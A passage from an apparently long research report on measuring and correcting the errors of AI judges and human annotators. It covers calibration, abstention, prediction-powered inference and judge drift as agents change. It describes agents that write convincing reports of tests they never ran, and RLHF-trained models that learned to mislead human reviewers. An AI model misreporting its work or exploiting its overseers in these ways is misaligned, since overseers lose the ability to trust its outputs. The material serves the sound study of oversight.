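Practice may still leave a gap between people of different ability. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and people recruited online without regard to ability. Some people in each group first had about five minutes of training, which pointed out typical faults in AI-generated faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and included ten trials with feedback. In one experiment, everyone then tried to pick the AI-generated face from a pair. The experiment had four cells like those of the earlier design, with different people in each.

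| | Errors without training | Errors after training | Removed by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 58% | 52% | 6 points |
| Super-recognisers | 46% | 36% | 10 points |
| Removed by skill | 12 points | 16 points | |

The 95% intervals around the two training effects extend about 5 and 6 points either way, so the groups may have gained equally. Training did not close the gap between them. Untrained online participants did worse than chance because the AI faces looked more real to them than the real ones, and training brought them only to about chance. The training lasted only five minutes, however, and more might have helped.

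Gray and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier training studies. One found a gain of roughly 10% from advice and feedback, while another found no significant effect from any of three kinds of training. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a short session left people 2.79 percentage points more accurate than an untrained group. The trained people got better at spotting synthetic faces and worse at recognising real ones, so part of the change was probably that they became stricter about which faces they accepted as real.

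Teams should judge whether practice has worked by the accuracy of reviewers' verdicts, since reviewers can feel more capable without judging better. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled attempts at social influence all became faster and significantly more confident, but the improvement in the quality of their labels varied between groups.

### Telling annotators about the writer

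Annotators can misread a dialect they don't know, and telling them which dialect they are reading may help when training them in it would be too expensive. Sap (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that features of African American English were linked to higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect as offensive. Annotators who were told a tweet's dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

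Mozilla's *AI trained to identify hate speech* quotes a news report that puts the reduction in bias at 11 percent, without giving a starting rate. A fall in "offensive" labels also doesn't prove that annotators judged better. They may have understood harmless tweets they would otherwise have misread, or they may have become more lenient about every tweet in the dialect, including abusive ones. To find out which, a team would need people who know the dialect well to label the tweets as harmless or abusive, and would then have to compare how often the annotators accepted each kind.

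Unfamiliarity with a dialect may not be the main reason annotators misjudge posts written in it. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), white and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English (the difference was 0.14 standard deviations). In another part of the study, conservative annotators gave higher offensiveness ratings. Race is a crude stand-in for knowing a dialect, but these results suggest that attitudes matter too. Knowing who wrote a post doesn't necessarily change annotators' attitudes, and *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that it can even reinforce their biases.

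Replacing human annotators with a language model would not remove the bias. All 19 models tested in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) rated texts in this dialect as less professional in tone than texts in standard American English.

### Examples and further training for AI judges

The easiest way to familiarise an AI judge with the cases is to put worked examples in its prompt. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested this with models that judged whether responses respected human rights, giving them two examples of acceptable responses and two of violations. Three of the models hardly changed. A fourth, Fanar, had been too lenient, and it caught substantially more violations with the examples. The paper concludes that the examples mostly changed how strict the judges were, without making them better at detecting violations. Examples can still be useful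 if a judge's errors came from being too strict or too lenient.

Examples can also hurt performance. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested how well models predict disagreement among human annotators, comparing prompts with and without examples in 75 settings. Examples significantly helped on some datasets and hurt on others. The guidebook of clues about AI-written text, described earlier, improved GPT-4o's detection but worsened o1's. A team therefore has to test its examples on other deployment cases before adopting them.

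The best results come from examples very close to the case, but these may work more like a reference answer than practice. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), model judges came closer to the researchers' careful labels when they saw human annotations for the same prompt. In one setup, these included people's labels for the response the model was judging. Seeing those labels can improve a verdict, but the improvement doesn't show that the judge learned anything it could use on a case without annotations.

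Further training changes the judge itself. For a reward model, developers can sample outputs from the current system, have people compare them, and continue training on a mixture of old and new comparisons. The closest evidence that this works comes from judges. For example, maths judges improved when Singh and colleagues retrained them on newer answers. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot responses, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences predicted people's choices 50.5% and 55.8% of the time on two measures, compared with 47.9% and 50.4% for a majority vote of eight untrained judges. There were three choices, including a tie, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

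*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how many labels retraining takes. The paper studies decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. Such models can grade responses, but most of the paper's tests involved sorting texts or answering multiple-choice questions, so the evidence about overseers is indirect. When sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, a model with 0.6 billion parameters was right about 19% of the time and one with 4 billion about 56%. After training that included 300 labelled messages from this task, they reached 55% and 69%.

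Practice thus raised the small model's score by about 36 points and the large model's by about 12, and the small model with practice did about as well as the large one without it. The effects of practice and skill can evidently overlap a great deal. In a separate test of the small model, 150 labels raised accuracy from 18% to 40%, but with 75 labels the improvement was too uncertain for the researchers' procedure to accept the update.

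Retraining can also lower accuracy on the old cases. Saeed and colleagues mixed earlier examples into each round of training. When they left these out, the small model's average accuracy over old and new tasks was 4.8 points lower. Their procedure also tests each update on separate cases and discards it unless accuracy on the new task clearly improves and accuracy on old ones falls by no more than 5 points. But it rejected an update to the larger model that would probably have helped, because 80 test cases were too few to confirm a gain of 2.5 to 7.5 points.

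### Passing cases to someone else

An overseer can abstain when it is likely to be wrong and leave the case to a person or model that knows the material better. This requires a risk score for each verdict, such as one minus the overseer's stated confidence, and a cut-off above which the overseer abstains.

Saeed and colleagues set the cut-off with a method called Learn-then-Test, which tests possible cut-offs on a calibration sample, from strictest to most permissive. At each cut-off, it counts the errors among the cases the judge would answer and calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate. If the limit is below the target, the cut-off passes and the method moves to the next. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last cut-off that passed. With a target of 10% and 90% confidence, a cut-off at which the judge answers 100 calibration cases can pass with 5 errors but not with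 6.

This guarantees, with 90% probability over the choice of calibration sample, that at most 10% of the judge's answers will be wrong. The guarantee holds only if calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable, meaning they behave like random draws from a single pool, so it does not cover deployment cases of a new kind.

The researchers measured what happens without one on nine altered or unfamiliar sets of cases, with three training runs of each model. The table compares a cut-off on the model's highest probability with a cut-off on a risk score trained to predict errors. That score also uses the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options.

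| Model and risk score | Cases answered | Answers wrong | Tests with over 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, highest probability | 43% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, trained score | 38% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| 4 billion parameters, highest probability | 56% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| 4 billion parameters, trained score | 56% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

The trained score kept the average error rate below the target, but the rate in some sets was still above it. Someone else would also have had to judge 44 to 62% of the cases.

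Abstention fails when a judge is confidently wrong. On the bank messages and a set of financial tweets, even the small model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30 to 60% of the time, so no confidence cut-off could have separated out a useful number of safe answers. When the researchers removed the right option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, their full system abstained in only about 40% of cases.

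Passing on the cases that look least like the familiar ones worked badly. A score based only on each case's distance from the familiar ones ranked errors above correct answers 54% of the time for the small model and 50% for the larger one, where 50% is chance. Some unfamiliar cases were easy, and some familiar-looking ones were hard.

The second overseer also has to be right where the first is wrong. Saeed and colleagues cite research by Rao and Callison-Burch in which decision models and more expensive LLM judges made errors on the same items. Before paying for a second overseer, a team can test it on a random sample of deployment cases with reference verdicts, including some that the first overseer would have kept. If both fail on the same cases, passing those cases on adds cost without much benefit.

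### Correcting the average

Sometimes the team only needs the true share of good outputs, *g*. Let *T* be the overseer's true acceptance rate, *F* its false acceptance rate and *J* the judged rate, which is the share of all outputs that it passes. The overseer passes a share *T* of the good outputs and a share *F* of the bad ones, so

*J* = *gT* + (1 − *g*)*F*.

Subtracting *F* from both sides gives *J* − *F* = *g*(*T* − *F*), and therefore

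*g* = (*J* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is the Youden index.

Suppose a judge passes 60% of an agent's runs. On a calibration sample, it passed 90% of the good runs and 30% of the bad ones. The corrected success rate is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. At that rate, 100 runs would include 50 good ones, of which the judge would pass 45, and 50 bad ones, of which it would pass 15, which gives the observed 60%.

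Now suppose the agent has started to write convincing reports of tests it never ran, and the judge's false acceptance rate in deployment is really 45%. The true success rate is then (0.6 − 0.45) / (0.9 − 0.45) = 33%. The judged rate is still 60%, so the team can't tell from the judge's verdicts that its corrected figure of 50% is wrong.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025, revised in 2026) apply this correction to LLM judges and derive a confidence interval for it. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval is

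*g* ± 1.96 × √[*J*(1 − *J*)/*n* + (1 − *g*)²*F*(1 − *F*)/*m*<sub>bad</sub> + *g*²*T*(1 − *T*)/*m*<sub>good</sub>] / (*T* − *F*),

where *n* is the number of outputs the judge scored, and *m*<sub>bad</sub> and *m*<sub>good</sub> are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the calibration sample. With 1,000 judged runs and 100 calibration cases of each kind, the example gives 50% ± 10 points. Judging a million more runs would reduce this only to about ±9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration sample. The interval also doesn't reach down to 33%. It allows for having too few calibration cases, but not for having the wrong ones.

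The correction still works under one kind of shift, a change in the share of good outputs between calibration and deployment. Its formula uses *T* and *F* from the calibration sample, but not the share of good outputs there. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the share of good outputs ranged from 25 to 75% in calibration and was always 50% in deployment, and the corrected estimate stayed unbiased throughout.

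The assumption is that *T* and *F* are the same in both places. Unfamiliarity can break this assumption, since an overseer that doesn't recognise a new kind of error passes more bad work. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt could change a judge's error rates. They suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group, and then averaging. This handles a change in the mix of familiar groups, but not a group with no calibration cases, such as the multi-agent runs in the earlier example.

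Their test on real data did not address this problem, because they randomly split the same data into calibration and test sets. They used GPT-4.1-mini to judge comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time, depending on the chatbot, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

A team with money for 200 reference verdicts might do better to collect them on a random sample of deployment runs and ignore the judge. If half the runs are good, the sample gives an interval of about ±7 points, compared with ±10 for the correction, and requires no assumption about the judge. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, at a success rate of 50%, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right more than about 85% of the time before the correction can do better than the random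 sample. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

### Adding reference verdicts from deployment

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge verdicts with a few reference verdicts. In its basic form,

estimate = judged rate on all outputs + average of (reference verdict − judge's verdict) on the checked outputs,

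where a pass counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. Suppose the judge has scored 10,000 of the new runs and passed 60%. Experts check 300 at random and find 100 good and 200 bad. The judge had passed 90 of the good runs and 90 of the bad ones, 180 in all, so its count was too high by 80 runs, or 26.7 points. The estimate is 60 − 26.7 = 33.3%, which is right even though the judge's false acceptance rate has risen.

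The experts' 300 verdicts alone would also have given 33.3%. The judge adds information about whether the checked runs are typical. If the judge had passed 60% of the checked runs but only 55% of all runs, the estimate would drop by 5 points. With a mediocre judge, this adjustment can add more noise than it removes. In the example, the 95% interval is ±5.3 points for the experts alone and ±5.9 for the experts and judge combined. A later version called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, the interval is ±4.8 points, about the same as for the experts alone with 65 more verdicts.

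The judge helps more when its verdicts follow the truth more closely. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) measured this with models that predict the properties of proteins, using 500 laboratory measurements as the reference. PPI++ helped only as much as 0.3% more measurements would have when the predictor was almost unrelated to the measurements, and as much as 36.8% more with the best predictor, whose correlation with them was 0.49. The intervals stayed reliable with every predictor, so using a poor one did little harm.

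The reference verdicts have to come from deployment. The table shows what each method would give on average for the judge from the example, whose original calibration sample was half good and half bad.

| Change in deployment | True rate | Judged rate | Rogan–Gladen, old sample | Prediction-powered, old sample | Prediction-powered, deployment sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
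| Fewer good outputs | 20% | 42% | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| False acceptance rises to 45%, fewer good outputs | 33% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 33% |

With an old sample, prediction-powered inference fails even when the judge's error rates haven't changed, because the average difference between judge and reference depends on the share of good outputs. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would also be correct in the last row if the team re-estimated *T* and *F* from the deployment sample.

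Both methods are noisy when reference verdicts are very scarce. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the success rate and the judge's two error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that is plausible given the labelled cases. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with standard methods. A version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were fewest.

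### Recalibrating scores in a new domain

Many judges report a probability that an answer is right, and teams use it to decide what to accept or send for review. A judge is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. When the scores are too extreme, a team can rescale them with temperature scaling, which uses a single number. A temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). Platt scaling fits a second number, which can also shift all the scores up or down.

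Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a rescaling learned in one domain works in another. Their 1,176 tests covered 13 judges, answers from two small models, and eight domains that included maths, code and summaries. In the main set of 448 tests, Platt scaling from another domain made the probabilities worse 34% of the time, and temperature scaling from another domain did so 13% of the time. Temperature scaling fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new domain made them worse 9% of the time. Each test had only 24 answers, so these averages are more reliable than any single result.

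The difference in accuracy between the two domains did not reliably predict how much harm Platt scaling did. The correlation was only 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it was 0.09 with answers from the other small model.

Afrin and Shihab also derived a formal test from the gap. If a judge's rescaled scores average 70% but only half the answers are right, the scores must be off by at least 20 points on average. A team can therefore prove that a rescaling has failed, but only with a great many labels. In simulations, the test detected no failures with 128 labels per domain and only 13% of them with 1,024. On the real data, with at most 16 labels from the new domain, it did not reject any rescaling.

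Scores that pass this test may still be unsafe to use, because the averages can match while every score is wrong. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a score of 25% and the other half 75%. In one domain, those percentages of the answers are in fact right. In another, 75% of the low-scoring answers are right and only 25% of the high-scoring ones are. Half of all answers are right in both domains, but every score in the second is off by 50 points.

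No method can correct for a judge's unfamiliarity with a new domain without labels or further assumptions. If the judge gives every answer the same score, the true rate of correct answers could be 25% or 75%, and the unlabelled answers would look the same either way. Any estimate will be off by at least 25 points in one of those cases. Sixteen labels would provide direct but limited evidence of the true rate.

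Better probabilities don't guarantee better decisions either. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling fitted on the other domains and accepted answers that scored at least 0.5, the judges accepted 37% of answers instead of 74%, and the average loss from their decisions rose from 0.51 to 0.73. The cut-off had suited the original scores and needed adjusting once scaling changed them.

### What these remedies do for a lack of skill

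Rescaling can improve individual verdicts if the overseer already ranks cases well and only its cut-off is wrong. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied groups of people looking for rare blast cells and found that when the average person missed more than half of them, taking a majority vote among more people raised the miss rate. Larger groups missed fewer cells once each image's share of votes was converted into the actual proportion of blast cells among images with similar shares. For example, if 40% of people flag a typical blast cell and 10% flag a normal one, a cut-off of 25% separates the two, while a majority vote labels both as normal.

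Rescaling an overseer's scores can't help with cases that the overseer doesn't distinguish. If it gives a good run and a bad run the same score, any rescaling gives both the same new score. Afrin and Shihab prove that a rescaling that keeps the scores in order also doesn't change the chance that a good answer outranks a bad one. Telling the good run from the bad one takes more information, more practice or another overseer.

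Correcting an average requires less of the overseer. In the first worked example, the judge wrongly passed 15 of 50 bad runs. The correction accounts for how many bad runs passed, so the team can report a success rate of 50%, but it can't identify which runs they were. If the team trained another model on the passed runs, a quarter of those runs would be bad.

Even the average becomes impossible to recover as the Youden index approaches zero. Suppose a judge passes 65% of good runs and 55% of bad ones, so its index is 0.1. With 1,000 judged runs and 100 calibration cases of each kind, a corrected success rate of 50% has a margin of about 74 points either way, which is too wide to rule out any success rate. The team would learn far more from checking 200 runs itself.

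## When the overseen system changes

A judge can become less accurate when the system it judges changes, even if the judge stays the same. For example, a company might upgrade its agent, or train a model to win the judge's approval, and the judge then sees outputs unlike any it has judged before.

### Why old outputs can't reveal new errors

Many teams keep a fixed set of outputs with reference verdicts, known as anchors, and have the judge score them again periodically. If the judge's verdicts start to differ from the reference verdicts, something about the judge has changed. With anchors, MagicSchool could have noticed its supplier's upgrade.

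Suppose the anchors are 200 runs by the first version of an agent, and the judge gets 176 of them right. The second version starts to write convincing reports of tests it never ran, and the judge passes most of those runs. The judge still gets about 176 of the anchors right, because neither it nor the anchors have changed. Only reference verdicts on the second version's runs can reveal the judge's new errors.

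### Thirty-five coding agents and three fixed judges

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how much a fixed judge's errors vary between real agents. The main data come from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix bugs in open-source Python projects. Li collected the fixes, called patches, from 35 public submissions for the same 250 issues. All the submissions used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a language model work on a command line, but they differed in the model, its settings or the version of the program.

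Each judge saw the project's name, the issue description and the patch, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. The reference verdict came from the project's own tests. By those tests, the agents resolved between 20% and 78% of the issues.

| Judge | Median false acceptance rate (range across agents) | Median true acceptance rate | Rank correlation of false acceptance with agent's ability |
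|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% (8–95%) | 90% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% (10–90%) | 87% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% (2–69%) | 78% | 0.87 |

Agents fail on different issues, and some issues are harder to judge, so the wide ranges don't prove that the judges treated agents differently. For the last column, Li therefore compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches on the same issue. The judges passed failed patches more often when they came from agents that resolved more issues overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 (1 means two orderings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated). After the adjustment for issues, false acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the better half of the agents than for the weaker half.

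The judges also passed more of the better agents' correct patches, but that increase was smaller, so they became worse at telling good patches from bad ones as the agents improved. The Youden index had a rank correlation of −0.75 with agent ability. Li shuffled each judge's verdicts among patches with the same issue and the same test result. None of the 200 shuffles produced correlations this strong, so the mix of issues can't explain them.

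The pattern recurred with eight configurations of OpenHands, another program for running coding agents, where the correlation with false acceptance averaged 0.94. Li designed this follow-up after seeing the first results and reused the same 250 issues, so it extends the finding to other agents but not to other tasks. Fifteen existing judges of web agents showed the same tendency when checked against experts' verdicts, but that dataset has only four agents, too few for a significant result.

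### A prediction that came out backwards

In the web-agent data, language-model judges also passed a larger share of failed runs on tasks that at least one other agent had solved (23 to 26%) than on tasks that no other agent had solved (12%). This may be because failures on solvable tasks are near misses, which look almost right. Before reading any verdicts on the patches, Li predicted the same pattern in the coding data.

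The judges passed failed patches 38 to 48 points less often on issues that every other agent had resolved than on issues that none had, which is the opposite of the prediction. Allowing for differences between agents and projects reduced the gap to between 20 and 24 points but didn't reverse it. Perhaps bad patches are easier to recognise on issues that most agents can resolve. Whatever the reason, near misses on easy tasks can't be a general explanation for false acceptance.

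Li also tested whether agents' messages persuade judges to accept bad patches. For 2,100 combinations of agent and issue, each judge scored the patch alone, the patch with the agent's final message, and the patch with a message by the same agent about another issue. Adding the agent's final message changed false acceptance by −1.5 to +0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The judges in the main study saw no messages, so persuasive summaries couldn't have caused the pattern there. The cause must be in the patches or in the tests that Li used as the reference standard.

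### When the tests are wrong

A project's tests may reject a good patch because they require a detail that was missing from the issue, such as the exact wording of an error message. If this happened more often to better agents, the judges would have been right to pass more of those agents' "failures".

Li had another model, GPT-5.5, re-examine a sample of patches alongside the maintainers' own fix. Its assessments contradicted the test results for 41 of 175 patches that failed the tests but were accepted by most of the judges, and for 86 of 175 that passed the tests but were rejected by most of them. Many of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the test results. But these contradictions were no more common for better agents' failed patches than for weaker agents', and adjusting for them hardly changed the link between agents' ability and false acceptance.

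Faulty tests are therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, though GPT-5.5 may miss the same errors as the judges. Li has prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers to label, but they had not yet supplied any labels when the paper appeared.

The study was also meant to have a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, but an outage stopped it with an eighth of the patches left to judge. Li removed it from the main analysis before reading any verdicts on the patches. On the patches it did judge, its errors also depended on the agent. Li recorded the plan and its changes in a private repository, so outsiders can't check which parts were written before the results.

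### The effect on release decisions

Li chose 20 pairs in advance, each an older agent and its successor, to see whether these errors would change a decision to release the new version. In 49 of the 60 comparisons made by three judges, the judge and the tests led to the same conclusion about whether the new version was better, worse or too close to call. No judge favored a version that the tests had clearly shown to be worse, but in eight comparisons the judge found a clear improvement where the tests couldn't establish one, and in three it missed an improvement that the tests did establish.

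The eight extra "improvements" are a sign of overconfidence, not proof of bad releases, because the new version also scored higher on the tests in six of the eight cases. A clearer example of the risk is a change to Claude Sonnet 4.5's settings and the program around it. The measured effect on the tests was −0.4 points, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

A simulated judge whose errors didn't depend on the agent would have disagreed with the tests more often, in about 33% of comparisons instead of 18%. Any imperfect judge makes the difference between two versions look smaller, but here leniency towards better agents offset this by making the difference look larger. On average, the version-dependent part of the error added 6.8 points to the new version's apparent gain, and the shrinkage removed about 4. A team can't rely on the two effects cancelling, since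 a new version may look better when it isn't.

The effect was much worse on tau-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service test that Im used. On retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62%, but GPT-6 Sol judged GPT-4o better by 17.8 points. The shop's policy forbids an agent from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule an average of 7.4 times per successful conversation, and GPT-4o 0.5 times. The reference verdict depends on the final state of the database, so breaking the rule doesn't affect it. Sol cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

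Sol was therefore applying a stricter standard, so its measured error varied with the agents' habits. Whether Sol was wrong depends on whether the shop cares about the rule, and the shop has to decide that before anyone calibrates Sol.

### Correcting a new version with old error rates

A team that has measured its judge's error rates on the old version of a system may want to reuse them for the new one. Two identities in Li's paper show the effect of this reuse.

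Let *T* and *F* be the judge's true and false acceptance rates on the old version, and let *Y* = *T* − *F* be its Youden index there. The true success rates are *g*<sub>old</sub> and *g*<sub>new</sub>, and the true gain is *D* = *g*<sub>new</sub> − *g*<sub>old</sub>. On the new version, the judge's acceptance rates change by Δ*T* and Δ*F*. The share of the new version's outputs that it passes is

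*J*<sub>new</sub> = *F* + *Yg*<sub>new</sub> + δ, where δ = Δ*T* × *g*<sub>new</sub> + Δ*F* × (1 − *g*<sub>new</sub>).

The judge would have passed *F* + *Yg*<sub>new</sub> with its old error rates, so δ is the version-dependent part. It passes a share *F* + *Yg*<sub>old</sub> of the old version's outputs. Subtracting one from the other gives a judged gain of *YD* + δ, and therefore

error of the raw comparison = δ − (1 − *Y*)*D*.

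The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old rates subtracts *F* from *J*<sub>new</sub> and divides by *Y*, which gives *g*<sub>new</sub> + δ/*Y*. If the team knows the old version's true success rate from its labels,

error of the corrected comparison = δ / *Y*.

The correction removes the shrinkage but enlarges the version-dependent part, because it divides that part by a number below 1. Suppose *Y* is 0.4, the version-dependent part is 5 points and the true gain is 4 points. The table also uses success rates of 60% and 64%, and old acceptance rates of 90% and 50%. On the new version, the false acceptance rate rises to about 64%.

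| | Old version | New version | Apparent gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 64% | 4 points | – |
| Judged rate | 74% | 80.6% | 6.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Corrected with old error rates | 60% | 76.5% | 16.5 points | 12.5 points |

In the raw comparison, 2.4 points of shrinkage offset part of the 5 points. The correction removes that offset and multiplies the 5 points by 2.5. With these values of *Y* and δ, the correction would be more accurate than the raw comparison only if the new version were more than 29 points better than the old one or more than 12.5 points worse. If the judge's error rates were the same for both versions, δ would be zero and the correction would be exact.

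On the 20 pairs of coding agents, the correction raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The judges' median Youden indices were 0.19 to 0.38 on these versions, so dividing by them multiplied any version-dependent error, as well as sampling error, by roughly 3 to 5. In simulations with no version-dependent error, the correction still multiplied the average error by about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

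The factor of 5.2 is uncertain because in a quarter of Li's resampled datasets, at least one Youden index fell to zero or below and the correction failed. The factor also depends on the judge. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 judged before the outage, the correction raised the average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. But reusing error rates also made comparisons worse on the web-agent and customer-service data.

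### Sharing one calibration sample between models

Teams face the same problem when they compare two models and want to label outputs from only one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any estimator that relies on such a shared calibration sample, not just Rogan–Gladen, divides the mismatch between the models by the Youden index.

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The last column uses prediction-powered inference with a separate calibration sample for each model.

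| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw judge | Shared calibration | Separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

Gemma was better in biology, but the shared calibration made it look much worse, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Separate calibration correctly showed that Gemma was better but exaggerated the difference.

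Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's Youden index on the two models before sharing calibration between them. With Mistral Large as the judge in biology, the index was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, a clear sign that calibration should not be shared. In maths, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could have been due to chance, yet shared calibration still gave Qwen a false lead that appeared certain. A team can therefore use this check to rule out sharing but not to show that it is safe. The check also requires labelled outputs from both models, so the team must still do much of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid.

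### Testing whether a calibration still holds

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose testing the judge's calibration on each new system. They use labelled outputs from one system to fit a curve that turns the judge's scores into predicted reference scores. For a new system, they collect perhaps 50 to 200 reference scores and average the differences from the predictions. If the average clearly differs from zero, the old calibration has failed, and the team has to refit it or stop reporting absolute scores for that system.

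The experiment used 4,961 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5's scores, from 0 to 1, as the reference. A calibration fitted to Llama 3.3 70B passed the test for a second run of the same model, for the model with a different system prompt, and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a version designed to give confusing, unhelpful answers, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31. All these systems answered the same prompts, so a team that watched only for changes in users' questions would have missed the failure.

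The one system that failed was an extreme case, and a passing result doesn't rule out smaller errors. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 100 labels give a margin of error of about ±0.04, so the test could miss a 4-point gain. Errors that cancel out can also produce an average near zero.

It still makes sense to test each new system separately, because only some of them cause trouble. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studies a program that watches part of a coding agent's run and predicts whether the run will succeed. The program isn't an LLM judge, but it faces the same problem. Cao tested it on each of ten agents after training it only on other agents. For most pairs of new agents, its confidence errors typically differed by only 2 to 4 points. But it was overconfident by about 14 points when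 it predicted success for GPT-5 mini and by about 11 when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. Cao could not confirm these two exceptions on a second benchmark.

### Auditing both versions on the same tasks

A paired audit avoids reusing old error rates. The team picks tasks at random, gets reference verdicts on both versions' outputs for each task, and compares the two success rates. It can then use prediction-powered inference to include the judge's verdicts on all the tasks. Judge errors that differ between versions don't bias the result, because the team has reference verdicts on outputs from both versions.

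However, the judge adds little. In Li's simulated audits of 80 tasks, the 95% interval was 14.9 points wide with the tests alone and 14.2 points wide, or 5% narrower, when the judge's verdicts were added at the best weight. Giving the verdicts full weight widened the interval to 19.8 points. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where their results differ. The judges were worse than usual at telling success from failure on those tasks.

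Detecting small improvements also takes many tasks. Suppose two versions get different results on 25% of tasks, and one is 5 points better overall. Li's formula gives the number of audited tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting this difference on future tasks as about 780 without a judge and about 610 with a fairly informative one. Both numbers exceed the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Li suggests using a judge to choose which comparisons to audit, and the audit to decide on the release.

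### Training against human approval

A new version is harder to oversee if developers trained it on the overseer's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, which has learned from people's ratings. If the raters have a weakness, the language model may learn to exploit it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They tried two reward models here, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. In another task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, a setup meant to imitate reviewers who try only a few simple inputs.

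Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after the training. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after it.

| Task | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | All errors before | All errors after |
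|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. Reviewers spent at least as much time on the later outputs, but 71% to 90% of reviewers, depending on the task, made more errors on them. After training, the models' wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a reviewer wrote, while earlier wrong programs typically failed the first test. Models rewarded in training for truly correct answers misled people far less often.

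### What the re-examination found

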